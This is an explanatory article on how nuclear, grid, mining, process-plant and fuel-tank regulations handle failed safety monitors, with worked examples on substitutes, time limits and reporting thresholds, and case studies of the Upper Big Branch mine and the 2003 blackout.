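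The template for the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design, also suggests that judgement played a large part. It requires two sump level channels, and the NRC's 2014 draft gives the operator 14 days to restore one if the other still works. Operators of the older plants get 30 days after losing the only required sump monitor, which is more time for a greater loss of sump monitoring. The comparison does not prove that either limit is wrong, because the designs differ in other ways.

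The risk of running without a leak detector would be difficult to calculate because the detector does nothing after a pipe breaks. By contrast, the effect of losing an emergency pump can be modelled directly, since less water would reach the core after a break and damage would become more likely. The NRC wrote in 2009 that leak monitoring is not a precursor to any accident the plant has analysed and does not mitigate one. In a model built only from those accidents, losing the detector would add no risk, so the formula would set no limit on how long the plant could run without it.

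That answer would be wrong, because the detector reduces the chance that a crack becomes a break. To account for this, analysts would have to estimate how often cracks leak before they break, how long they leak first, and how likely staff are to notice the leak by other means. Suppose a working detector finds a leak within an hour and an orderly shutdown takes another six. With the detector out of service, a daily inventory balance might take 24 hours to find the same leak, which would bring the total to 30 hours. The outage then adds risk only from cracks that leak for between about 7 and 30 hours before breaking, since staff would catch slower cracks in time without the detector, and faster ones would break before the shutdown was complete even with it.

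The result depends heavily on how common those cracks are. If a plant has one every 10,000 years, and 1 in 1,000 of the resulting breaks damages the core, losing the detector adds 1 in 10 million per year to the core-damage frequency. With an accepted risk of 1 in a million, the formula allows an outage of ten years. If such cracks are a hundred times as common, it allows about 36 days. These figures are only illustrative. Cracks that grow this fast are probably too rare for operating records to show reliably how often they occur, so the completion time would still depend mostly on judgement.

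## Backups and compensatory measures

A reactor can run for weeks without its sump monitor if staff do a daily inventory balance instead. Other rules treat substitutes differently. Some don't require a report if the operator has a working backup. Some allow a longer outage when there is a substitute, while others expect a substitute and still require a report. The strictest accept no substitute, and work must stop until the monitor is working again.

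### A working backup can remove the duty to report

US nuclear fuel factories, and other US licensees that hold plutonium or enriched uranium but are not covered by the reactor notification rules, report equipment failures under 10 CFR 70.50(b)(2). The current text, eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, makes a failure reportable if it meets three conditions. A regulation or licence must require the equipment in order to prevent excessive releases or radiation exposures, or to limit the consequences of an accident. The requirement must apply at the time of the failure. And there must be no redundant equipment "available and operable to perform the required safety function". The licensee must telephone the NRC within 24 hours of discovering the failure and send a written report within 30 days of the call.

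Suppose a licence requires air monitoring to protect workers who handle uranium powder, and the room has two monitors, either of which can do the job alone. Monitor A fails on Monday. As long as monitor B works, the licensee has nothing to report under this rule, whether A is out for ten minutes or ten weeks. On Thursday, with A still broken, B loses power for ten minutes. The rule has no minimum duration, so those ten minutes are reportable. That makes sense if the regulator cares whether the room had at least one working monitor.

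"Available" and "operable" presumably exclude different monitors. A working spare locked in a storeroom is not available, and a wall-mounted monitor with a clogged filter is available but not operable.

The reactor rules on eCFR count redundant equipment only if it is in the same system. The fuel-factory rule does not state this condition, so a backup elsewhere in the plant might count.

A backup can also count even if it is much slower. The NRC gave an example when it endorsed NEI 13-01, the industry's guide on lost emergency equipment. Plants declare an emergency if the reactor coolant becomes too radioactive, and some can detect this with either a monitor or a laboratory sample. If the monitor is out of service, the operator need not report the outage as long as staff can still take and analyse samples. The NRC accepted that sampling might delay the declaration, but did not consider that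 a significant impairment. By contrast, if a plant's only means of recognising an earthquake fails, the loss is reportable even if its wind and flood instruments still work.

The NRC was deciding whether it would need to know about the outage, not whether sampling is as safe as monitoring. The first is a lower standard, so a substitute can make a telephone call unnecessary and still be a poor replacement for the monitor.

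### A substitute can lengthen the permitted outage

The Nuclear Energy Institute's 2013 draft of NEI 13-01 calls a compensatory measure "viable" if it "can restore a required function in a reasonably comparable manner" and the plant wrote it into a procedure before the event. A viable measure is good enough to affect reporting. The final guide of July 2014 also uses the term.

The draft gives no numerical threshold for "reasonably comparable". It allows a compensatory measure to perform less well than the original equipment and to fall short of its design standards. The closest the draft comes to a threshold is a limit of about three hours in a related provision on estimating a radioactive release. A plant may list manual sampling or a hand-held monitor as an alternative source of data if the results can reach the control room within that time, whereas an installed monitor would show them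 immediately.

The requirement for a written procedure is easier to apply. A sampling round that an operator improvises on the night of the failure does not count as viable, even if it works. This makes it harder for operators to avoid a report by improvising a substitute.

In the version that the NRC endorsed, planned maintenance can leave staff unable to recognise one type of emergency for up to 24 hours before a report is required, or up to 72 hours if a compensatory measure is in place.

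The guide's provision on public warning sirens separates equal substitutes from inferior ones more clearly. Its reasoning could also apply to detectors, although sirens don't detect anything. If the backup method of warning the public meets the same design objectives as the sirens, the operator need not report the loss of the sirens while the backup is available. If the backup has federal approval but is less capable, the operator avoids a report only if the sirens are working again within 24 hours. The NRC said this cap limits reliance on the inferior method and encourages prompt repair.

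Process plants use a similar approach under IEC 61511, an international standard for safety instrumented systems. These systems combine a sensor with equipment that acts on its signal, for example by closing a valve. Technicians may bypass the sensor to test or repair it while the process keeps running. The standard allows this only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures, such as extra readings by an operator, reduce the risk enough. The plant must also set a time limit for any bypass in advance. If staff cannot keep the process safe without the sensor, they must bring the process to a safe state.

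The standard's "maximum permitted repair time" is the longest time allowed for repairing a fault after it is detected. The standard doesn't set a number of hours, but the choice affects the reliability that the operator can claim. Suppose a sensor fails about once every ten years, its self-test reveals the fault at once, and the process keeps running during the repair. A 72-hour repair time puts the sensor out of action for about 0.08 per cent of the time, and a 30-day repair time for about 0.8 per cent. A safety function at the second of the standard's four integrity levels may fail at most 1 per cent of the times it is needed, so a 30-day repair time would use up most of that allowance before counting hidden faults or a stuck valve.

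IEC 61511 does not require a plant to tell a regulator about a bypass. Any such duty has to come from national law or the plant's permit.

### Some failures are reportable despite a substitute

Under the endorsed version of NEI 13-01, the same substitute can remove the duty to report during planned work but not after an unexpected failure. Reactor sites have a technical support centre and other emergency facilities, where staff would assess an accident. If the operator closes one for maintenance, a simpler room without protected ventilation may serve as a compensatory measure. If the facility fails unexpectedly, that room is not enough, and the operator must report the failure unless it restores the lost capability within a set time or has a backup facility that meets the main design requirements.

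In its comments to the NRC, the industry proposed that the loss of a facility's protected ventilation should not count as a loss of function if procedures described what staff would do during a release. The NRC refused because the guide gives no credit for contingency or compensatory measures after an unplanned loss. The more lenient 2013 draft did not distinguish between planned and unplanned losses. It would have let an operator avoid a report for up to 72 hours by putting a viable measure in place within the time allowed for staffing the facility, typically 60 to 90 minutes.

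The operator still needs a substitute in practice, because a separate rule requires the plant to keep its emergency plan effective. Similarly, once an outage has passed its limit, the leak-detector specification requires staff to do the substitute checks and the operator to report.

The NRC says it treats planned work more leniently because staff remain aware of the plant's condition during a controlled activity. Another possible reason to report unexpected failures is that the regulator can learn from them, especially if other plants use the same equipment. This applies even when a substitute reduces the danger during the outage.

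### When the work must stop

Coal releases methane as machines cut into it, and the cutting bits can ignite the gas. Under the US rule 30 CFR 75.342, machines that cut or load coal at the working face must carry a methane monitor. The monitor must give a warning when methane reaches 1 per cent of the air, and must shut the machine down at 2 per cent or when the monitor itself is not working properly. The shutdown removes a source of ignition, though not the gas. Mine operators cannot keep the machine running by using a hand-held meter or patrol while the monitor is not working.

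The same regulations are more flexible about the sensors that detect fires along certain conveyor belts. If one sensor fails, the belt may keep running while a trained person monitors the air at that spot with a detector as sensitive as the rules require the sensor to be. If the whole system fails, trained people must walk the entire affected area every hour. This is a weaker substitute than monitoring at each sensor, perhaps because a mine would struggle to post that many people. A three-mile belt with a sensor every 1,000 feet has about 16 of them. The operator must log the malfunction by the end of the shift and keep the record available to inspectors for at least a year.

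Stopping the machine gives the operator a strong reason to repair the monitor, but also a reason to bypass it. On 13 February 2010, an electrician at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia disabled a monitor that had repeatedly shut down a continuous mining machine, which cuts coal with a rotating drum. Three witnesses said a supervisor had ordered the electrician to "bridge" the automatic shut-off, according to GPB's *Massey Mine Workers Disabled Safety Monitor*, which carried an investigation by NPR. Miners also told NPR that disabling monitors was relatively common and that managers justified it by misstating the regulations, as KPBS's *Massey Miners* (2010) reported. The mine's superintendent, Gary May, later admitted ordering the wiring changed that February, according to International Coal News. A court sentenced May to 21 months in prison for conspiring to impede mine inspectors.

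Seven weeks after the bridging, an explosion at the mine killed 29 people. Investigators from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) concluded that methane probably ignited at another machine, the longwall shearer, which had worn cutting bits and missing water sprays, and that coal dust then spread the explosion through the mine. MSHA did not attribute the explosion to the bridged monitor. It cited the operator for 12 violations that contributed to the disaster, none under the methane monitor rule.

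MSHA's laboratory tested the monitors recovered from the mine. Faini (2011), in *Executive Summary of Investigation of Machine-Mounted Methane Monitors*, reported no obvious evidence that anyone had bypassed the two longwall systems, and both shut off the power in air with about 2.1 per cent methane. On two of the five continuous mining machines, the monitor had wires with missing insulation that would have bypassed the shut-off if they had touched, but they were apart when the laboratory received them. None of the monitors logged data, so there was no record in them of whether or when anyone had bypassed them.

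The tests also revealed a gap in the automatic shut-off. Two of the continuous miners' monitors were wet and damaged. They showed only a fault message and kept the power off, as intended under the rule. The other three showed no fault but read too low, and until technicians calibrated them, they shut off the power only at 2.64 to 3 per cent methane. They may have drifted after the explosion, but if a monitor drifted this way in a working mine, the drift itself would not trigger a shut-off. Protection would then depend on the calibration that the rule requires every 31 days.

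Four months after the Upper Big Branch explosion, MSHA's head of coal mine safety, Stricklin (2010), warned in *Maintaining Methane Monitors in Permissible and Proper Operating Condition for Mining Equipment* that some operators were covering the sensors or bridging the shut-offs. The bulletin gave an anonymous hotline number. But MSHA had received no complaints about conditions underground at the mine in the roughly four years before the explosion, and miners testified that they feared retaliation. A rule that stops work when a monitor fails needs inspectors who look for bypasses, because the operator has the most to gain from hiding them.

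### How much protection a substitute loses

If a leak is equally likely to start at any time, a check every 24 hours finds it after 12 hours on average, while a continuous detector may find it in minutes. A leak of one gallon a minute releases an average of 720 gallons before a daily check finds it, and 10 gallons before a detector that responds in ten minutes does. If the check is a sample that takes three hours to analyse, the average delay rises to 15 hours.

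If a leak becomes dangerous D hours after it starts and staff check every T hours, their chance of finding it in time is D/T when D is less than T. The table assumes that each check gives an immediate and correct result and that the leak continues until someone finds it.

| Method | Average delay | Found in time if dangerous after 5 minutes | After 6 hours | After 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that responds in 1 minute | 1 minute | All | All | All |
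| Hourly patrol | 30 minutes | 8% | All | All |
| Daily sample | 12 hours | 0.3% | 25% | All |

Staff also need time to respond. If they need two hours to isolate a leak, the daily sample detects only 17 per cent of six-hour leaks early enough.

A substitute is equivalent to the monitor, at least in timing, if its longest delay plus the response time is shorter than the time the hazard takes to become dangerous. The average delay is not enough to show this. A daily sample can be as good as a detector for a leak that takes three days to become dangerous, but for one that takes six hours it is a poor replacement, though much better than nothing. Timing may also explain why mines can use patrols to look for belt fires but not for methane at the face, where a machine can release gas and ignite it within a few minutes.

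The calculation overstates how well sampling works if the hazard can come and go. A two-hour release has only a 1 in 12 chance of coinciding with an instantaneous daily sample, and later samples may show nothing. A device that draws air through a filter all day would catch the release, but staff would learn of it only when they analysed the filter.

### Permanent substitutes, tired people and shared causes

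An operator with an acceptable substitute has less reason to repair the monitor, especially if the substitute is cheap. The draft NEI definition lets a compensatory measure stay in place until the repair is complete, and sets no end date. In the uranium example, monitor A could stay broken for years without a report, unless the licence separately required both monitors. Time limits are the usual answer, but their effect depends on what happens when they expire, since a required shutdown costs the operator far more than a telephone call.

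An expensive substitute can push an operator to repair a monitor, much as a time limit does. Posting someone at a failed belt sensor around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about four full-time jobs, so repairing the sensor soon becomes cheaper. But a daily sample may take only half an hour, and an operator could keep that up indefinitely.

Substitutes also depend on people who may be tired, busy or under pressure. Occasional lapses matter less than long gaps. Suppose a worker on hourly patrols misses seven rounds in a day. If no two missed rounds are consecutive, the average delay in finding a leak rises from 30 minutes to about 48. If the worker sleeps through seven in a row, it rises to 100 minutes, and a leak could go unnoticed for eight hours. The belt-fire rule guards against long gaps by requiring the people on patrol to report their readings to an operator on the surface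 at least every 60 minutes, so someone should soon notice if the reports stop.

Regular reports are less useful if the readings are false or management does not want the checks done. MSHA found that examiners at Upper Big Branch often did not travel to the areas they had to inspect, and that in the weeks before the explosion nobody had checked for methane at the end of the longwall where it began. A regulator who accepts manual checks in place of a monitor needs some way to confirm that the checks were done.

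A backup may also fail for the same reason as the original monitor. If each of two detectors is out of action 1 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, both are out together 0.01 per cent of the time. If a tenth of each detector's downtime comes from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply, both are out about 0.11 per cent of the time, 11 times as often. Under 10 CFR 70.50(b)(2), the backup counts as long as it is operable, even if the fault that disabled the first detector is likely to disable the second a week later.

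The reactor rules address shared causes more directly. A separate provision on written reports covers cases where a single cause disables two independent channels of the same safety system. For backup electrical power, the eCFR definition requires an alternate source to have "minimum potential for common mode failure". IEC 61511 also requires plants to consider how far their layers of protection depend on each other.

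A worker patrolling with a battery-powered meter doesn't depend on the detector's cable, power supply or software, so this manual check, though slow, may be a more independent backup than a second detector of the same model. But a radioactive release can disable a vent monitor and also make the sampling point too dangerous to approach, leaving the plant without either the monitor or its manual substitute.

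## Time limits that separate a brief loss from a reportable one

When a monitor fails and no substitute is available, some rules require a report only if the loss lasts longer than a stated time. Regulators therefore don't receive reports of momentary faults. In US nuclear and grid rules, the limits range from 15 minutes to 72 hours, and few seem to be based on an estimate of what could go wrong in that time.

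### What counts as a "major" loss

Under 10 CFR 50.72(b)(3)(xiii), a reactor operator must telephone the NRC within eight hours of a "major loss" of the ability to assess an emergency, obtain an offsite response or communicate offsite. The rule sets no minimum duration and does not define "major". When the NRC wrote the rule in 1983, it named some of the systems it had in mind but did not explain how badly they had to fail.

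The NRC published more guidance in 1984, 1998 and 2000, and later acknowledged that much of it was unclear on this point and some of it seemed inconsistent. In January 2013 the agency rewrote the passage to focus on lost capabilities instead of individual systems, but operators still had to rely on engineering judgement, so two operators could reach different answers about the same fault. If a control room lost many of its indicators, for example, the operator had to work out which of them the emergency plan relied on, what the remaining ones could still show, and whether the difference was major.

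This rule seems to have led to too many reports. *Emergency Preparedness Reporting Requirement* (Lewis, 2014), a memorandum to the NRC's regional managers, described a "significant increase" in reports under the rule, many of which did not appear to involve a significant impairment of a plant's emergency response. A vague threshold would tend to have this effect when the regulator's policy is that plants should report if in doubt.

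The industry's remedy was NEI 13-01, which replaces the general phrase with "reportable action levels", thresholds that a plant sets in advance and staff can observe directly. The Nuclear Energy Institute wrote the guide after two public meetings with the NRC in spring 2013 and asked the agency to endorse it that October. Lewis let operators use it in the meantime to inform their judgement, except where it departed from existing NRC guidance. Agency staff already considered those departures technically acceptable, but because they changed earlier NRC positions, operators could not use them until the NRC formally endorsed the guide in September 2014.

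NEI 13-01 is optional, and a plant may still follow the NRC's guidance in NUREG-1022, so the same event can be reportable at one plant and not at another.

| Event | NUREG-1022 (2013) | NEI 13-01 (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sirens fail unexpectedly for a large part of the public; an approved but weaker backup works | Report if the loss lasts more than 1 hour | Report if the sirens are not back within 24 hours |
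| An emergency facility fails unexpectedly; a backup that meets the main design requirements is ready | Report if staff do not restore it within the time allowed for staffing it | No report |
| An emergency facility closes for 20 hours of planned work; it cannot reopen quickly and has no substitute | Report | No report |

### Fifteen minutes, 72 hours and 24 hours

The shortest limit, 15 minutes, excludes momentary faults. The Nuclear Energy Institute's 2013 draft guide called for a report when lost equipment left staff unable for more than 15 minutes to recognise one of the emergencies in the plant's plan. The same limit applied to the loss of control room displays and alarms that staff would need to follow an accident, estimate radiation doses outside the site or advise on protecting the public. The draft gives no calculation to support the 15 minutes, and the NRC's endorsement of the final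 guide does not discuss the figure.

The 15-minute limit may come from emergency planning. Appendix E to the NRC's Part 50 rules requires a plant to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the instruments indicating one. If the instruments are off for the first 15 minutes of an emergency, the declaration could come 30 minutes after the start instead of 15. A longer outage would take up more time than the plant normally has to decide.

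The 72-hour limit derives from an older NRC guide to emergency facilities, NUREG-0696, which suggests that their equipment should be unavailable for no more than about 1 per cent of the year, or about 87 hours. The Nuclear Energy Institute rounded this down to 72 to match other NRC reporting criteria. The draft does not explain why 1 per cent is the right share.

This calculation turns a yearly total into a limit on a single outage, and a facility can meet one without meeting the other. A facility with one 80-hour outage in a year meets the 1 per cent goal but exceeds the 72-hour limit. One with two 60-hour outages misses the goal, at about 1.4 per cent, although neither outage reaches the limit.

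The draft also allows the 72 hours only to an operator with a "viable" substitute. If a plant loses every listed source for a reading it needs to estimate a radioactive release, and had no viable substitute already in place, the loss is reportable without a waiting period. The loss is also reportable as soon as staff expect the repair to take more than 72 hours. If a vent monitor fails on Monday and the supplier cannot deliver a new part for three weeks, the operator cannot wait until Thursday to report it, because staff already know on Monday that the repair will take too long. A limit based on expected repair time gives the regulator earlier notice of long outages than one based only on elapsed time, but it depends on honest repair estimates.

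For emergency facilities, the draft also uses the time allowed for staffing the facility as a limit, which clearly relates to when the facility is needed. If staff would not arrive for 75 minutes, a power cut that ends after 40 minutes would not delay their work.

A later draft of the guide made an unexpected loss reportable if the capability "cannot be" restored within this limit, and some readers took this to mean that being able to restore it in time was enough to avoid reporting. The NRC said it had always meant actual restoration, and the final guide uses "was not restored" instead. So if staff could restore the power in 20 minutes but leave it off for two hours, the operator has to report the loss, unless a proper backup facility is available.

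The 24-hour exemption for planned maintenance has the weakest explanation. The NRC points out that staff stay aware of the plant's condition during planned work. That is a reason to treat such work more leniently, but it would support a limit of 12 or 36 hours equally well. Lewis explained that, until the endorsement, operators had to decide whether a planned outage was reportable before they started it.

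### A radiation monitor and a seismic monitor

The 15-minute clock starts only when a plant has no way left to recognise an emergency. For high radioactivity in the reactor coolant, a laboratory sample can replace the monitor, so the clock does not start when the monitor fails alone. If the monitor is off for three weeks and the laboratory's only analyser breaks for 40 minutes during the second week, only those 40 minutes count under the 2013 draft. The loss is reportable because both were unavailable for more than 15 minutes. If technicians had repaired the analyser in ten minutes, the operator would not have had to report either outage under this rule.

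When a plant has no backup for its seismic monitoring, the time limit starts as soon as that monitoring fails. The table combines the 15-minute limit from the draft with the rules for planned work from the version the NRC endorsed.

| Outage of the seismic monitoring | Reportable? | Deciding limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fails and returns after 10 minutes | No | 15 minutes |
| Fails and returns after 40 minutes | Yes | 15 minutes |
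| Off for 20 hours of planned maintenance | No | 24 hours |
| Off for 60 hours of planned maintenance, with no substitute | Yes | 24 hours |
| Off for 60 hours of planned maintenance, with a substitute from hour 24 | No | 72 hours |
| Off for 80 hours of planned maintenance, with a substitute from hour 24 | Yes | 72 hours |

If earthquakes strike at random, one is 30 times as likely to happen during the 20-hour outage as during the 40-minute one, yet only the shorter outage is reportable. The 2013 draft did not have this inconsistency, because its 15-minute limit made no exception for planned work. The endorsed version makes sense if the call is meant to let the NRC act, since the agency can do little about a job that staff have planned and expect to finish by the next day. As a safeguard, it also requires staff who discover during planned work that the monitor was already broken to consider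 whether the plant had an unplanned major loss before the work began.

Whether the 40-minute failure must be reported is less clear than the table suggests, because the monitor may be working again long before the operator's eight-hour deadline to call. In the draft, the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote that it expected reports only of ongoing conditions, following similar wording in NUREG-1022. But NUREG-1022 also makes events reportable for up to three years after they happen, unless it specifies otherwise. The institute listed this conflict as an open question for NRC staff. The draft records one staff comment that some reports after the fact might be necessary because of enforcement.

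This matters most for outages that end before anyone notices them. Suppose a seismic monitor loses power for ten days, and a routine restart restores it before anyone finds the gap in its records. Under the draft's interpretation, the operator would not have to phone the NRC, because the condition is over. The draft also notes that the rule on licensee event reports does not apply to losses of emergency preparedness. The NRC might therefore receive no event report of the ten-day loss, unless another requirement, such as the technical specifications, covered the monitor. Yet a 40-minute loss that staff noticed at once could lead to a call.

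### A quarter of the population for an hour

When a system can fail in part, a reporting rule needs to define the extent of the loss as well as its duration. The clearest example is the sirens that warn people living near a reactor. Under NUREG-1022, an operator has to report a loss that leaves "a large segment of the population" in the emergency planning zone, roughly ten miles around the plant, without a warning system for more than an hour. The NRC declined to set a number for "a large segment" because population and siren coverage differ so much between sites.

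NEI 13-01 sets the threshold at about 25 per cent of the zone's population. The NRC accepted this as reasonable, given that no other guidance had a figure. It did not derive the 25 per cent from how many people could be hurt or how quickly neighbours would pass on a warning.

The threshold is based on the number of people affected rather than the number of sirens lost. Suppose a zone has 100,000 residents and 80 sirens. If 12 sirens fail in a town where they reach 30,000 people, the loss is reportable after an hour, unless a backup makes reporting unnecessary. If 30 sirens fail along country roads where they reach 12,000 people, the loss is not reportable, even though more than a third of the sirens are silent. This is better than counting equipment, but each plant has to work out in advance which combinations of sirens would cross the limit.

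A threshold with two parts can still give odd results near its edges. If there were no backup, a failure that affected 26,000 of the residents for 61 minutes would be reportable, while one that affected 24,000 for a month would not, though the second loss is about 650 times as large in person-hours. The NRC noted that a loss below the reporting threshold may still break other rules, so the operator would have to repair the sirens, but the regulator would have to learn of the month-long failure some other way.

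### Thirty minutes on the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its event reporting standard, EOP-004, requires a report when a staffed control centre completely loses monitoring or control for 30 continuous minutes or more. In the version that took effect in 2019, the report is due within 24 hours of recognising that the loss has lasted 30 minutes, or by the end of the next business day if that is later.

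The 30-minute threshold matches two other limits in grid operation. NERC standards require grid operators to assess the state of their system at least once every 30 minutes, and 30 minutes is the longest they may exceed the limits that protect against a spreading blackout. Operators who lose all monitoring for half an hour have therefore probably missed a required assessment, and may have left a dangerous overload in place for too long. The threshold may not have been derived from these limits, but they give it a practical meaning that the 24-hour nuclear exemption lacks.

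"Complete" is easier to apply than "major" because an operator doesn't have to judge how serious a partial loss is, but it leaves partial losses outside the rule. A control centre that loses its alarms but still receives some data has not clearly suffered a complete loss of monitoring. "Continuous" also narrows the rule, because a system that fails for 29 minutes, recovers briefly and fails again may never reach the limit.

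### The alarm failure before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A joint US-Canadian task force found that operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, had lost their alarm system early that afternoon without realising it.

| Time | What happened | Minutes since the alarms failed |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | 0 |
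| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy's operators have seen no alarm | 18 |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails and a backup takes over | 27 |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | 40 |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and disconnects | 51 |
| 15:42 | The control room tells the computer staff that the alarms may not be working | 88 |
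| 16:06 | The loss of another major line starts the cascade | 112 |

The backup server failed because it had taken over the stalled alarm program along with everything else. The computer staff knew about the server failures and had restarted the main server by 15:08, but they did not check with the control room that the alarms were working. The operators took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy. Their displays still showed data, although some screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh.

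The lines disconnected because they sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, but the alarm failure kept the operators from responding. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 could have prevented the blackout. If the operators had known about the first lost line, they would have had an hour to prepare for the cut. The regional coordinator, which might have warned them, had trouble with its own analysis software for most of that afternoon.

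A rule like EOP-004 would not have helped in time. A 30-minute limit that ran from the start of the failure would have expired at 14:44, 21 minutes before the first major line disconnected, but nobody in the control room knew that the 30 minutes had started, and the report would not have been due until the next day. FirstEnergy might also have argued that the loss was not complete, because the displays were slow but still working. An eight-hour deadline like the nuclear industry's would also have been too late.

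The operators needed to know within minutes that their alarms had stopped. Another NERC standard, TOP-010, now requires a separate monitor that alerts operators when the alarm processor fails. A report to the regulator can help other utilities avoid the same software fault, and a day's delay matters very little for that purpose.

### Are the calls worth making?

The nuclear industry wants to make fewer non-emergency calls to the NRC, or none. In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the agency to remove every non-emergency notification requirement from section 50.72, including the one for a major loss of emergency assessment capability. The institute's broader reform proposals, on file with the NRC, include a chapter called "Eliminate Administrative Reporting Requirements".

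The NRC agreed to consider part of the petition. In July 2021 its commissioners told staff to go ahead, with two restrictions. The change must not shift the work of gathering and passing on information from operators to the agency's resident inspectors, who work at the plants. Staff should also abandon the plan if its costs outweighed its benefits or it "would unacceptably degrade the NRC's situational awareness". In November 2022 staff recommended keeping five of the reporting requirements, removing six and revising the guidance for two others. They sent the commissioners a draft rule in June 2024.

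In its analysis of the draft, the NRC compared the cost of changing the rules with the savings from fewer calls. Its central estimates are in 2023 dollars, before discounting.

| Group | Cost of making the change | Later effect | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | $332,000 | Saves $5,107,000 | Saves $4,775,000 |
| Reactor operators | $309,000 | Saves $3,995,000 | Saves $3,686,000 |
| State and local governments | $263,000 | Costs $65,000 | Costs $328,000 |
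| Total | $904,000 | Saves $9,037,000 | Saves $8,133,000 |

The agency would save more than the companies that had asked for the change. The industry would save roughly $39,000 for each of about 94 operating reactors over the period of the analysis, which is small compared with the cost of running a reactor. State and local governments would bear a small cost, because some require operators to pass on the same notifications and would have to adapt.

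The total falls to about $3.7 million if future savings are discounted at 7 per cent a year, and the NRC was 90 per cent confident that this figure lay between about $1.6 million and $6.1 million. The largest source of uncertainty was how many notifications operators would otherwise make.

The estimate covers only administrative work and includes no monetary cost for information that the NRC would receive late or not at all. The NRC held that the change would not affect its ability to protect the public. If losing the calls raised the chance of an additional billion-dollar accident by 0.8 percentage points over the period, the expected damage would cancel the undiscounted saving of $8 million. That would be a large effect for calls about non-emergency events, so the NRC's conclusion is plausible, but it rests on judgement about rare events.

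### The 2026 suspension and the proposed rule

The NRC stopped enforcing some of the requirements before it had changed them. Pham (2026), in *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002*, announced that the agency would not cite operators for past or future violations of five reporting criteria. They cover:

- discharges of emergency cooling water into the reactor system;
- events that lead to a news release or a call to another government agency;
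- genuine activations of certain safety systems;
- conditions that could have prevented a safety function;
- the transport of a radioactively contaminated person to an outside hospital.

Pham, the acting head of the NRC's enforcement office, cited the savings in the draft rule's cost analysis and recent presidential directives to reduce the burden on energy producers. The memorandum applied only to citations. Operators still had a legal duty to call, but inspectors did not have to record missed calls. This probably makes it hard for the NRC to know how many calls operators failed to make.

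The criterion on safety functions is the most important of the five for monitors. It required a report when technicians put a switch in the wrong position and briefly disabled two sets of neutron detectors. During the suspension, an operator in the same situation could have skipped the call without a citation. The operator would still have had to send a separate written report, so the NRC would have learned of the event up to 60 days after its discovery instead of within eight hours.

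The memorandum did not cover 10 CFR 50.72(b)(3)(xiii), so the NRC could still cite an operator for not reporting that it had lost the ability to recognise an earthquake, but would not cite one for failing to phone about the loss of a system that shuts down the reactor. These priorities are odd if the calls are meant to alert the NRC to the most serious failures. They make more sense if the agency thinks written reports and inspectors will cover lost safety functions well enough, since lost emergency monitoring does not have to appear in a licensee event report.

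The suspension was due to end on 23 November 2026, or earlier if new rules removed the five criteria. The proposal that the NRC announced in September 2026, "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight", would make the change permanent in some form. It affects several parts of the regulations, including Part 50. Section 50.72(b) of that part contains the requirements for non-emergency reports, so the proposal covers the notification rule, but gHale's summary does not specify which criteria would be removed.

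The final rule is planned for 31 March 2027, more than four months after the memorandum expires. Unless the NRC extends the suspension or finishes the rule early, it can enforce the old criteria again in the meantime. An operator who stopped making these calls in February 2026 may have to resume them in November and stop again the following spring.

### Fewer calls or clearer limits

The best argument for dropping calls is that many of them lead to no action. If a safety system starts when it should and the plant shuts down normally, the NRC may have no decision to make that day. Its resident inspectors will usually hear about the event anyway, and the operator can send a written report once it knows the cause. Unnecessary calls also take up control room staff's and NRC officers' time, as the agency found with its first list of notifications in the early 1980s.

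The argument for keeping prompt phone reports is that nobody can tell in the first hours which events will matter. A lost safety function may look like a simple wiring error until a second plant reports a problem with the same part. The NRC can notice the connection the same day if both operators phone, but might need two months if they only send written reports. Resident inspectors are an imperfect replacement because they do not work around the clock, and the commissioners have ruled out giving them the operators' job of collecting and reporting the facts. State officials may also depend on prompt notice, as North Carolina argued in 2000.

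In 2014, when the NRC was receiving too many reports of lost emergency capabilities, it kept the reporting requirement but endorsed clearer thresholds for how long and how complete a loss had to be. In 2024 it compared four options for the wider list of notifications, none of which introduced a minimum duration: leaving the rules alone, giving operators more time, removing requirements, and replacing some calls with written reports.

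A minimum duration for phone calls works when the danger grows with the length of the outage, as it does for a monitor that would detect a random event. If the limit for lost safety functions were 15 minutes, the operator who immediately corrected the neutron detectors' switch would not have had to phone. A time limit works less well when a short outage reveals a serious fault that staff happened to notice quickly. A written report is still useful in those cases, because a fault that lasted five minutes at one plant could last five weeks at another. Applying the limit only to calls, and keeping the written report regardless of duration, would remove many of the trivial calls while still recording the serious faults. The NRC would also still get prompt notice of long outages, which the 2026 suspension does not guarantee.

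## Failures that need no report if repaired in time

Under several US rules for fuel tanks and pipelines, an operator can avoid a report by repairing a fault before the report is due. Unlike the 15-minute and 72-hour limits, these rules don't depend on the length of the fault itself. But they mostly cover damage to the tank or pipe, so a pipeline operator who loses leak detection altogether may not have to report it.

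### A leak alarm at a fuel tank

Filling stations keep fuel in underground tanks, which their owners must monitor for leaks. The current eCFR text of 40 CFR 280.50, *Reporting of suspected releases*, requires owners to report a suspected leak within 24 hours, unless the agency in charge sets another reasonable period. Grounds for suspicion include fuel in a nearby basement and a leak alarm.

The owner need not report the alarm if the monitor proves defective, the owner immediately repairs, recalibrates or replaces it, and further monitoring does not confirm the leak. The rule does not define "immediately", but an owner who is still waiting for a part when the 24 hours run out can hardly rely on the exemption.

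Suppose an alarm sounds at 9:00 on Monday.

| What the owner finds and does | Report due by 9:00 on Tuesday? |
|---|---|
| The sensor is faulty; a new one, fitted that afternoon, shows no leak | No |
| The sensor is faulty; a new one, fitted that afternoon, also sounds the alarm | Yes |
| The sensor is faulty, and the new one will arrive on Thursday | Yes |
| A power surge set off the alarm | No |
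| Fuel has leaked into the tank's outer shell but no further; the owner removes it and repairs the tank at once | No |

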